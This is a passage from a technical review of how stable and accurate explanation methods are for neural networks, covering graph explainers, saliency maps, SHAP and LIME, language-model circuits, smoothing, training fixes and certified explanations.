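A trained network may not rely on the planted house, so a low score here could reflect a fault in the network rather than in the explanation. A removal test on BA-Shapes makes this unlikely for DeepLift. Removing the edges DeepLift marked as important lowered the predicted probability by only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for random edges and 0.34 for the edges GNN-LRP marked. DeepLift did much better on film reviews converted to graphs, where removing its edges lowered the probability by 0.25, compared with 0.09 for random edges. Its failure therefore seems specific to the artificial graphs, where all nodes have identical features and only the connections carry information.

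Yuan and colleagues observe that the more accurate methods tended to be less steady. On BA-Shapes, the methods rank in exactly the same order by accuracy as by how much their accuracy changed. Since the proposed error bar is really a shift in the average, it is more informative to subtract it from the accuracy score. If noise lowered accuracy throughout, this leaves about 0.74 for GNN-LRP on BA-Shapes, 0.71 for GNNExplainer, 0.70 for GNN-GI, 0.66 for PGExplainer and 0.53 for DeepLift. This is the same order as without noise, and the order is also unchanged on BA-Community.

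Explanations can also change a great deal while their accuracy stays about the same. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy as sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the explanation's edges alone lead the network to the same prediction. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, the ratio FASS uses for top-100 overlap, applied here to edges. When they ran GNNExplainer with different random seeds and kept its top ten edges, the index was 0.80 on one set of molecules but only 0.18 on graphs of actors who had appeared in films together, which means that two runs shared about three edges out of ten. Yet sufficiency barely changed between runs, and Kosan and colleagues conclude that many graphs have several different explanations of similar quality.

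A method's accuracy can also be consistently poor. CLEAR looks for changes to a graph that would reverse the prediction. On the same molecules, its results from different seeds had an index of about 0.2, while its failure rate stayed between 82% and 84%.

Gan and colleagues measured accuracy on noisy copies of photographs, using the heat map made for the original photograph. They compared ordinary heat maps with ones smoothed by their method, MeTFA, which makes heat maps for ten noisy copies and, for each pixel, averages the attributions nearest the median. The scores below are insertion minus deletion for 1,000 photographs, so higher is better. ScoreCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients, RISE hides random parts of the image, and IGOS searches for a small region that decides the prediction.

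| Method | Clean, ordinary | Clean, smoothed | Noisy, ordinary | Noisy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

Smoothing reduced the accuracy of ScoreCAM and RISE by about 7% on clean photographs but improved that of IGOS. On noisy copies of the photographs, it improved all three methods and more than doubled RISE's score.

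The size of these gains is doubtful. They come mostly from insertion, since smoothing made deletion slightly worse under noise for ScoreCAM and clearly worse for IGOS. The smoothed insertion scores for ScoreCAM and RISE, about 1.29, are also probably inflated. Gan and colleagues divide insertion by the model's score for the complete image, so a value above 1 means that partly filled noisy images scored higher on average than complete ones. The noise probably reduced some complete images' scores to almost zero, which made the ratios very large. Keeping only noisy copies for which the model's prediction stayed the same would have limited this.

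Gan and colleagues suggest that ordinary heat maps do better on clean photographs because they pick up features that noise easily destroys. But if the classifier uses those features on the clean photograph, the ordinary map describes that prediction better. A smoothed map instead describes what the classifier relies on across many similar photographs.

Gan and colleagues measure spread as the standard deviation of each pixel's attribution across noisy copies, averaged over pixels and images. For RISE on one network, smoothing reduced this from 0.116 to about 0.05, so the maps changed less. However, the paper gives no spread for the ten accuracy scores behind each average, so we can't tell which map has the steadier accuracy.

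### Differences between inputs

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) argues for examining how score drops are distributed across a dataset. It gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to read a patient's heart trace. The doctor wants to know which part of that trace the model used, which an explanation method's average accuracy over all patients doesn't show.

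The main illustration from Wei and colleagues uses artificial signals with two short bursts of higher frequency, and a model that judges whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold. They used DeepSHAP, a fast way of estimating Shapley values in neural networks, to rank the time steps by importance. They then replaced the top 15% with random values and divided the drop in the model's score by the original score. This relative drop averaged 0.66, but of the four signals they show, two had large drops and two had almost none. In the successful cases, the top-ranked steps clustered in a burst, while in the failures they were scattered along the whole signal.

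The four signals are illustrations and don't show how often DeepSHAP fails across the dataset. Its average drop is too high for it to fail on half the signals. A drop measured this way can't exceed 1, so if half the drops were near zero, the average would be at most about 0.5.

To summarise the distribution, Wei and colleagues use skewness and excess kurtosis:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}} \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3$$

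Here $\kappa_i$ is the average of the deviations from the mean, each raised to the power $i$, so $\kappa_2$ is the variance. Negative skewness means most drops are high, with a tail of lower ones to the left. High kurtosis means a sharp peak with long tails. They consider a method robust if its skewness is strongly negative and its kurtosis is high.

Skewness and excess kurtosis don't measure how wide the spread is, because both stay the same if every drop is multiplied by a positive constant. Suppose one method has drops of 0.90 on four inputs and 0.50 on the fifth, while another has drops of 0.09 on four inputs and 0.05 on the fifth. Both have a skewness of −1.5 and an excess kurtosis of 0.25, but the first method's drops and their standard deviation are ten times as large.

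Wei and colleagues' own results show the problem. They tested six methods on the artificial signals without noise and at three noise levels, training a new model each time. They rescaled each measure so that the worst of the six methods gets 0 and the best gets 1, with skewness reversed so that higher is better. These are the averages for a convolutional network:

| Method | Average accuracy | Skewness | Kurtosis |
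|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Kernel SHAP was the least accurate method every time but had the highest kurtosis, because nearly all its drops were close to zero. Wei and colleagues point this out and recommend checking the average first, then examining the distribution only if the average is satisfactory.

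The skewness column almost repeats the accuracy column, partly because drops can't exceed 1. When their average is close to 1, most drops must bunch near 1, and any low values form a tail on the left. A standard deviation and a low quantile would add more information.

The spread also measures variation between inputs rather than between noisy copies of one input, so it partly reflects how sensitive each input is to removal. Wei and colleagues examined this by training a model to be less confident about signals near the decision threshold. The distributions generally improved even though the explanation methods had not changed, and the methods' ranking stayed the same. Differences between inputs therefore need not invalidate a comparison of methods on one model, but they make the spread a poor estimate of how unreliable any one method is.

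### Models trained on different samples

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, aimed to measure trueness and precision separately, citing the measurement standard that defines both terms. They used 25 two-class datasets, from medical records to phishing websites. From each dataset they drew 200 training samples with replacement, fitted several kinds of model to every sample, and ranked the features with each explanation method. They repeated this with smaller training samples, which made the models less accurate.

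Liu and Udell's precision measure compares the top ten features of every pair of rankings by counting the swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C differ by one swap out of a possible three, an unweighted distance of 1/3. Liu and Udell give more weight to swaps near the top and reverse the scale so that 1 means complete agreement.

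Trueness is harder to measure because nobody knows the correct ranking. Liu and Udell use the share of samples that produce the most common top three. This share is an upper limit on how often the method finds the correct top three, because no other top three occurs more often. The two are equal if the most common top three is correct.

An upper limit on accuracy can be far above the true accuracy. Suppose 120 of the 200 samples rank the top three as A, B, C, 50 rank them as B, A, C, and the rest give other results. The share is 0.60, but if B, A, C is correct, the method was right only 25% of the time. The measure is higher when rankings agree, as is the precision measure, so Liu and Udell in effect measured precision twice.

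When models were inaccurate, SHAP applied to XGBoost did best on both measures, for individual predictions and for whole models. When models were accurate, the coefficients of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gave the best rankings of features for a whole model, and SHAP applied to a random forest gave the best explanations of individual predictions. SHAP always did better than LIME on individual predictions. These findings show which rankings hold up in a new sample of data, but they don't establish which rankings are correct.

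A method's stability also depends on what is varied. XGBoost did well in Liu and Udell's tests when models were inaccurate, but its explanations were the least stable in Tolay's test of intrusion detectors. Liu and Udell trained new models, each of which may have relied on different features, while Tolay added noise to the inputs of fixed models. Both results can hold because a method that is stable across training samples may still be unstable when inputs are noisy.

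### Circuits found from different prompts

A circuit is an explanation of a model's behaviour over many prompts, so its accuracy can vary with the prompts researchers use to find it. Méloux and colleagues studied methods that give every connection in a language model an importance score. To calculate the exact score, researchers replace the signal on one connection with the signal an altered prompt would produce, then measure how much the output changes. Doing this for every connection takes too long in larger models, so most researchers estimate the change from gradients. They average the scores over the prompts and keep the most important connections as the circuit.

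Circuit error measures accuracy as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree, so lower is better. The Jaccard index measures stability as the overlap between two circuits' connections.

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. In one, the model had to name the person who receives something in a short story. In another, it had to complete a date with a later year than the one given. The third was choosing the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun. They drew 100 sets of prompts with replacement from the original set and searched for a circuit each time. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases:

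| Source of prompts | Mean error | Coefficient of variation of error | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set | 0.440 | 0.123 | 0.561 |
| Newly generated | 0.300 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.799 |

For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections, and 0.799 means about 89%.

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 0.74 or more. Without that task, the rows have mean errors of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, and mean overlaps of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. New prompts and paraphrases then look almost equally good, while resampling looks even less stable than before.

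When Méloux and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama on the story task, all seven ways of finding a circuit on the original prompts had errors of at least 0.69. The mean error after resampling was also 0.69, so resampling evidently didn't cause the high error. The error probably came from something else about the original prompts, or from the size of the circuits found with them. Méloux and colleagues take the high error under resampling as a sign that circuits don't generalise to small changes in the data, but these results suggest another explanation.

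The results for each model and task are more informative than the averages. These individual results are for resampled prompts, with the most accurate circuits at the top. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

| Model and task | Mean error | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
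| GPT-2 small, stories | 0.11 | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama, years | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Llama Instruct, years | 0.21 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Llama, stories | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Llama Instruct, stories | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Llama Instruct, verbs | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama, verbs | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Llama's circuits for the verb task have the lowest coefficient of variation in the table and one of the highest overlaps, but they disagree with the full model on 80% of prompts. The coefficient makes GPT-2 small look about seven times as variable as Llama on this task. GPT-2 small has the smaller standard deviation, but its coefficient is higher because its mean error is much lower.

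Overlap is a poor guide to how steady the accuracy is. In the top four rows, the standard deviation is nearly constant, while overlap ranges from 0.33 to 1.00. The overlap of 1.00 calls for some caution because the published results also report a difference of exactly zero between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, which can't be right if their outputs differ on 8% of prompts. Without this row, overlap still varies by a factor of two.

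Changing the settings also produced largely different circuits that were about equally accurate. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the years task, six of seven ways of finding a circuit gave errors of 0.19 or 0.20. Two of those six circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since two circuits of those sizes can't overlap by more than 0.36.

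Circuits change so much partly because the importance scores of their connections vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Connections near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few prompts change.

In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues made the altered prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the numerical representations of the words, varying its size from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the size of the noise, and their overlap was most erratic at about 0.2. This noise defines the comparison from which the importance scores come, unlike noise added to an input to test whether the same explanation is still accurate. A circuit found with weak noise shows which connections respond to small changes,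 and one found with strong noise shows which respond to large changes, so they can both be correct. The researchers therefore recommend testing several noise sizes and reporting how the circuit changes.

They also tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes. A more serious problem is that this threshold ignores error. With newly generated prompts, Llama's circuits for the verb task had an overlap of 0.80 and an error of 0.77, so a circuit can nearly meet the threshold while misrepresenting the model on most prompts.

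### Whether accurate methods are also steadier

Studies disagree on whether more accurate methods are also more robust. Yuan and colleagues found that the more accurate methods changed more under noise, whereas Wei and colleagues found that robustness generally went with higher average accuracy. Kosan and colleagues recommend two methods for sufficiency, RCExplainer and GNNExplainer, which were respectively the most and least steady overall across random seeds in their benchmark. RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal reliably changes the prediction, had overlaps of 0.70 to 0.97. A method can therefore be both accurate and steady, though RCExplainer's sufficiency was below par on two of the datasets. Among the circuits, both the most and the least accurate had high overlaps, while those in between had low ones.

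Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kosan and colleagues' overlaps compare explanations with each other, while Yuan and colleagues tracked a change in accuracy. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect no consistent relationship. If a score drop $D$ always lies between 0 and 1, then $D^2$ is never larger than $D$. With an average drop of $m$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathbb{E}[D^2] - m^2 \le m(1 - m)$$

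A method with an average accuracy of 0.66, such as DeepSHAP, can have a standard deviation as high as 0.47. At an average of 0.95 or 0.05, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.22. Accuracy can therefore vary most for methods with middling averages and much less for very good or very bad ones.

Which relationship a study finds therefore depends partly on which methods it includes. Variation will tend to rise with accuracy when a study compares useless methods with mediocre ones, and to fall when it compares mediocre methods with excellent ones. Yuan and colleagues' set included DeepLift, which was close to guessing, and noise reduced even their best methods to about 0.74, well short of the maximum. The limit only sets how large the variance could be, so finding the steadier of two middling methods requires measuring both.

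### A rule for choosing

Because a low spread can come from either end of the scale, average accuracy has to come first. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Make one set of noisy copies that keep the model's prediction. Run every explanation method on it, along with a random ranking of the features, using the same number of removed features and the same replacement value throughout.
2. Set aside any method whose average score drop is not clearly larger than the random ranking's, or is too small for the intended use.
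3. For the remaining methods, compare the standard deviation and the 10th percentile of the drops for each input, with an interval for the difference between methods.
4. Report the average and the spread together, and state what varied.

A random ranking serves as the baseline because there is no natural threshold for a passing score drop. On BA-Shapes, this baseline would have ruled out DeepLift, since random edges caused a drop more than four times as large as DeepLift's. How far a method must exceed the baseline is a practical decision.

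The third step shouldn't automatically favour the smaller standard deviation. Suppose we require an accuracy of at least 0.8 on BA-Shapes, which leaves GNN-LRP, GNNExplainer and GNN-GI. GNN-GI changes least under noise, but its estimated accuracy on the noisy graphs is 0.70, compared with 0.74 for GNN-LRP. Choosing GNN-GI would mean accepting less accurate explanations on average, with or without noise.

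GNN-GI could still be the safer choice if its worst explanations were more accurate than GNN-LRP's, which is why the rule includes the 10th percentile. We can't tell from the published averages whether this is the case, but we could from the ten separate scores for each node.

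## Why some explanation methods vary more than others, and how to reduce it

How much a method's accuracy varies under noise depends mainly on how sharply the model's output curves near the input, whether the method samples at random, and how finely it divides up the input. The remedy depends on the cause, and some remedies make explanations less accurate.

### Sharp bends in the model

A model's gradient can change a lot while its output barely moves. Take the function

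$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_1) + 0.8x_2$$

near the input (1, 1), where the output is about 1.8. The sine term is a ripple that never shifts the output by more than 0.01. But the gradient for $x_1$ is $1 + \cos(100x_1)$, which swings between 0 and 2, and a change of 0.031 in $x_1$ can take it from one extreme to the other. The gradient for $x_2$ is always 0.8.

Suppose noise moves $x_1$ by up to 0.031 in either direction, so that $x_1$ is equally likely to land anywhere in one cycle of the ripple. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first whenever $\cos(100x_1)$ is below −0.2, which happens on 44% of the noisy copies. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by about 1.0, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.8. The score drop for the top-ranked feature is about 1.0 on 56% of the copies and 0.8 on the rest, with a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A method that always ranked $x_1$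 first would average 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which comes from the noise in $x_1$.

Each of these gradients is correct, since it is the exact slope at its own copy of the input. Their measured accuracy still varies because the removal test makes a large change to the input, while the slope only describes the model's response to a tiny one.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show how curvature limits the stability of gradients. For a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they derive

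$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function $H$. The $x_1$ part of the example has this form, with a weight of 1 and a maximum curvature of 100. A shift of 0.01 can therefore change its gradient by at most 1, and the largest change that actually occurs is 0.96.

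Many real networks are built from ReLUs, which make them piecewise linear. Their gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundary with the next. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, gradients also increasingly resemble white noise as networks get deeper, and standard training does nothing to prevent this.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path, which removes the problem in the example. With a baseline of zero, it attributes about 1.0 to $x_1$ and about 0.8 to $x_2$ on every copy, so the ranking never changes. In deep networks, IG's maps still contain much of the noise despite the averaging.

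Shapley values also give about 1.0 and 0.8 here, because they depend on the model's outputs rather than its gradients. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general bound for methods of this kind. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Then the explanations $\phi$ of those inputs satisfy

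$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \le g \cdot h \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

The factor $g$ depends on what replaces a removed feature, and $h$ on how the method combines the resulting outputs:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacement: fixed values, or values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features | $g = L$ |
| Replacement: values drawn to fit the remaining features | $g = L + 2BM$ |
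| Combination: Shapley values, Banzhaf values, or removing one feature at a time | $h = 2\sqrt{d}$ |
| Combination: average output when the feature is present, as in RISE | $h = \sqrt{d}$ |

Here $d$ is the number of features and $B$ is the output's largest possible absolute value, which is 1 for a probability. $M$ measures how quickly the plausible values of the missing features change as the remaining features change. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight all subsets of features equally.

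In the example, $L$ is about 2.15, so shifting the input by 0.031 can change the Shapley values by at most 0.19. The largest actual change is 0.05, while the gradient can change by 2 over the same distance. Removal-based methods are stable if the model's output changes slowly with the input, but gradient methods are stable only if the gradient also changes slowly.

Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. For an image with 150,528 values, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 776, so the bound permits far larger changes than are likely to occur. The bound also assumes exact calculation over all subsets of features. In practice, LIME and SHAP sample the subsets, which adds more variation.

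### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP estimate attributions from randomly altered copies of the input, so a second run on the same input gives a different result. These are the average overlaps that Warnecke and colleagues found across three runs, for the top 50 features on DAMD and the top ten on the other systems:

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradient, IG and LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
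| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 | 1 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 | 1 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 1 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 1 |

On DAMD, two SHAP runs shared on average only about 0.33 features out of 50. DAMD is an extreme case because the researchers gave LIME and LEMNA only 500 altered copies to estimate attributions for up to half a million instructions.

Drebin+ has a different problem. The regression needs altered copies that the detector labels differently, but only 31% of the harmless apps switched labels in at least 5% of their randomly altered copies. With so few contrasting examples, the result depends heavily on which ones the method draws.

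Quadrupling the number of samples only halves the typical error. Suppose the true attributions of two features are 1.0 and 0.8, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. About one run in four then puts the features in the wrong order. Four times as many samples reduce this to 8%, and sixteen times as many to 0.2%. Sampling need not cause much variation if the number of samples suits the problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, for example, reported nearly identical SHAP runs.

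The scores of 1 in the last column don't measure the effect of input noise. In the ripple example, the plain gradient returns the same ranking every time for the same input, yet it puts the wrong feature first on 44% of the noisy copies. Fixing LIME's random seed would raise all its scores in that column to 1 without making its explanations more accurate.

### Coarse and fine explanations

Grad-CAM was the most stable method in the FASS benchmark, plausibly because its heat maps are coarse. Each map has the same resolution as the convolutional layer it comes from (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). On a 7 × 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. An object that moves by three pixels crosses less than a tenth of a cell, so the map hardly changes. In a map with one value per pixel, the same movement puts every edge on different pixels.

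Grad-CAM also averages the gradients over all 49 positions of each filter's map. If the gradients at different positions fluctuated independently, averaging would reduce the fluctuations by a factor of seven. One could test how much Grad-CAM's coarse resolution contributes to its steadiness by averaging plain gradients within each cell of the same 7 × 7 grid and checking whether they become as steady as Grad-CAM.

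Coarseness is unlikely to be the only factor, because methods with similarly coarse maps differ in stability. *CF-CAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with three related methods on lung images under increasing gradient noise, and Grad-CAM's maps changed the most.

A coarse map also limits accuracy. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) points out that Grad-CAM can miss small or low-contrast features. If a classifier relies on a spot that fills a tenth of one cell, even the best Grad-CAM map can only mark the whole cell, so most of the *k* pixels that a removal test removes come from the irrelevant area around the spot.

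### Deliberate manipulation

The same sharp bends that make gradients unstable under noise also make them easy to manipulate. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that minor changes to an image can produce a very different explanation while the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the false explanation in advance. As Warnecke and colleagues describe the attack, it searches for a change $\delta$ to the input that minimises

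$$d_e\big(g(x+\delta), e_t\big) + \gamma\, d_p\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

where $g$ is the explanation method and $e_t$ is the explanation that the attacker wants. The first term is the distance between the actual explanation and the wanted one. The second is the change in the prediction, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search avoids it.

Slack and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP by changing the model rather than the input. Both methods send the model altered copies of an input. These copies look unlike real data, so an attacker can train a detector to recognise them. A lender could, for example, use a racially biased model for real applicants and a harmless one for the altered copies, so that LIME would describe the harmless one.

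A second bound from Lin and colleagues shows why this works. The explanations of two models differ by at most $h$ times the largest difference between the models' outputs. If removed features get unrealistic replacement values, that largest difference is taken over unrealistic inputs too, where the lender's disguised model and an openly biased one give different outputs. If the replacements fit the remaining features, only realistic inputs count, and on those the two models give the same outputs. LIME-style attacks then fail to hide the bias, but the explanations may be less stable under input noise because of the extra term $2BM$.

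These attacks are harder to carry out in security systems. The attack on gradients requires the model's parameters, and Slack's attack requires control over how the system handles inputs. Warnecke and colleagues also note that a yes-or-no feature can't change by a tiny amount, and that arbitrary changes to an app's code are likely to break the app.

An explanation that varies little under random noise can still be manipulated. Suppose it changes only when the input moves in one particular direction. Random noise in an image with 150,528 values spreads over all directions, so typically only 1/388 of its length lies in that direction. An attacker can put the whole change in that direction, which moves the image 388 times as far along it with a change of the same length. Sampling also misses rare failures, and an attacker needs only one. Even if the explanations of 50 noisy copies are all accurate,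 the failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad reduces the effect of sharp bends by averaging the gradients from $S$ noisy copies of an input:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \delta^2 I)$$

In the ripple example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 multiplies the cosine in the gradient by $e^{-(100 \times 0.03)^2/2}$, or about 0.01. The gradient for $x_1$ then stays within about 0.01 of 1, so it never falls below 0.8 and the ranking no longer flips.

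This result assumes an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies, the average gradient still has a standard deviation of 0.10 and falls below 0.8 about 2% of the time. With 200 copies, it almost never does. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of copies, so 50 copies take 50 times as long as one gradient. Smoothing IG with 50 copies and 200 steps per explanation would take 10,000 passes through the network per input.

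Too much noise makes the explanation less accurate. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's noise from 0.1 to 2.0 on images of handwritten digits. The explanations became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, but their infidelity fell at first and then rose. A moderate amount of noise therefore improved both measures.

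### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Another approach limits how strongly gradients affect the explanation. Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients (ERIG) follows a path from a baseline to the input, as IG does. At each step $k$ it divides the change in the output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the features:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

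where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that step. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. For two features with gradients of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 3$, and 0.52 and 0.48 at $\tau = 30$. A jump in one gradient therefore shifts less of the total. The closest competitor, IDGI, uses weights proportional to the squared gradients, which here would be 0.8 and 0.2.

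Across eleven networks, ERIG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next best method, and it takes about 25% longer per step than IG. On deletion, it did better than IG on all six ImageNet networks in the main comparison and roughly matched IDGI. SmoothGrad did worse than IG on all six, but this doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because SmoothGrad smooths the plain gradient, not IG.

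The practical benefit is probably smaller than the factor of 47 suggests. For the six ImageNet networks, the largest change in ERIG's raw attributions was 31 to 200 times smaller than the next best method's. Relative to the size of the explanation, it was only 1.4 to 13 times smaller. Even this may overstate ERIG's advantage, because nearly equal weights give every feature a similar share of the output. This large shared component makes percentage changes look small without making the ranking of features any steadier.

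An explanation's feature ranking can change a lot even when its numerical values change little. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows two altered explanations of one image. The numerically closer one shared only 36% of its top 50 features with the original, while the other shared 92%. Measuring the variance of ERIG's score drop on noisy copies would show whether an analyst's list becomes more dependable.

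At very high temperatures, ERIG gives every feature the same attribution, so its explanations don't show which features matter. The researchers found that fidelity peaked at an intermediate temperature, and they recommend a temperature of about 3.

### Training the model for steadier explanations

If the instability comes from the model, one can train a smoother model. Bhusal and colleagues tested adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then trains on the changed image. They also tried a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The results below show each network's accuracy and the relative output stability of its plain gradient explanations. Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output, so lower values mean more stable explanations. ImageNette is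 a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

When Gaussian noise left the prediction unchanged, adversarial training made the heat maps more similar to each other, and the blur made them more similar still. Adversarial training worsened relative output stability, though. The blur recovered some of the loss, but ordinary training still scored best in every comparison, including those with IG and those on a third dataset. These results are harder to interpret than the ones for Gaussian noise, because relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output. Adversarial training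 makes the output change less, so the ratio can rise even if the explanation also changes less.

The blur did not make the explanations less faithful in Bhusal and colleagues' removal test. Yeh and colleagues likewise found that, on handwritten digits, explanations of an adversarially trained network had lower sensitivity and infidelity with every method they tried. The main drawback is lower predictive accuracy. Losing a quarter of the accuracy on ImageNette for steadier heat maps would rarely be worthwhile.

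Chen and colleagues propose R2ET, which needs less computation because it avoids the repeated search for harmful changes. That search took 40 steps per image in Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training. R2ET instead adds one term to the training objective that widens the gap between the gradients of the top *k* features and the rest, and another that reduces curvature. The gap and the curvature both affect whether a ranking flips. In the ripple example, the average gap is 0.2, while the gradient for $x_1$ varies by 1 in each direction. If the ripple were one tenth as high, the gradient would vary by only 0.1, and $x_1$ would always rank first. Chen and colleagues report that models trained with R2ET keep their accuracy.

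Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is simpler still. Lin and colleagues found that it made Shapley values steadier on wine-quality data and handwritten digits. Their bound predicts this, because smaller weights limit how fast the model's output can change.

All of these methods produce a new model, so they can't help an analyst who needs to explain the predictions of a detector already in use.

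### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that a stated part of an explanation stays the same under every change up to a stated size, including the worst one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Turn the heat map into a yes-or-no map by marking the top $K$% of pixels as important.
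2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and make such a map for each noisy copy.
3. Certify a pixel as important if more than a share $\tau$ of the maps mark it, and as unimportant if more than a share $\tau$ leave it unmarked. Give no verdict on the other pixels.

The verdict on each certified pixel then holds for every change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

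where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a short enough shift can't turn a large majority of votes into a minority.

The guaranteed range can be very small. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. Noise with that standard deviation has a typical length of 58 in an image with 150,528 values, so the certificate covers only changes up to about 1/575 as long as the noise used to obtain it. Raising $\tau$ or $\sigma$ extends the range, but a higher $\tau$ leaves more pixels uncertified and a higher $\sigma$ makes the underlying model perform worse.

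The guarantee applies to the smoothed yes-or-no map rather than the original heat map. It holds only at a chosen confidence level because the procedure estimates the shares by sampling. It also doesn't cover accuracy, since a method that marked the same pixels in every image would have all of them certified. Anani and colleagues therefore also tested whether the certified pixels lay on the right object and whether removing them lowered the model's confidence. Among 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, LRP and RISE had the best balance of stability and accuracy. The procedure requires computing one explanation for every noisy copy.

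*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for graph networks that holds with certainty. Its method, XGNNCert, assigns every possible edge to one of $T$ groups and builds $T$ subgraphs. Each subgraph contains the real edges from one group and all possible edges, real or not, from several others. The network classifies each subgraph, and an explanation method ranks that subgraph's edges. A vote across the subgraphs then determines both the class and the important edges.

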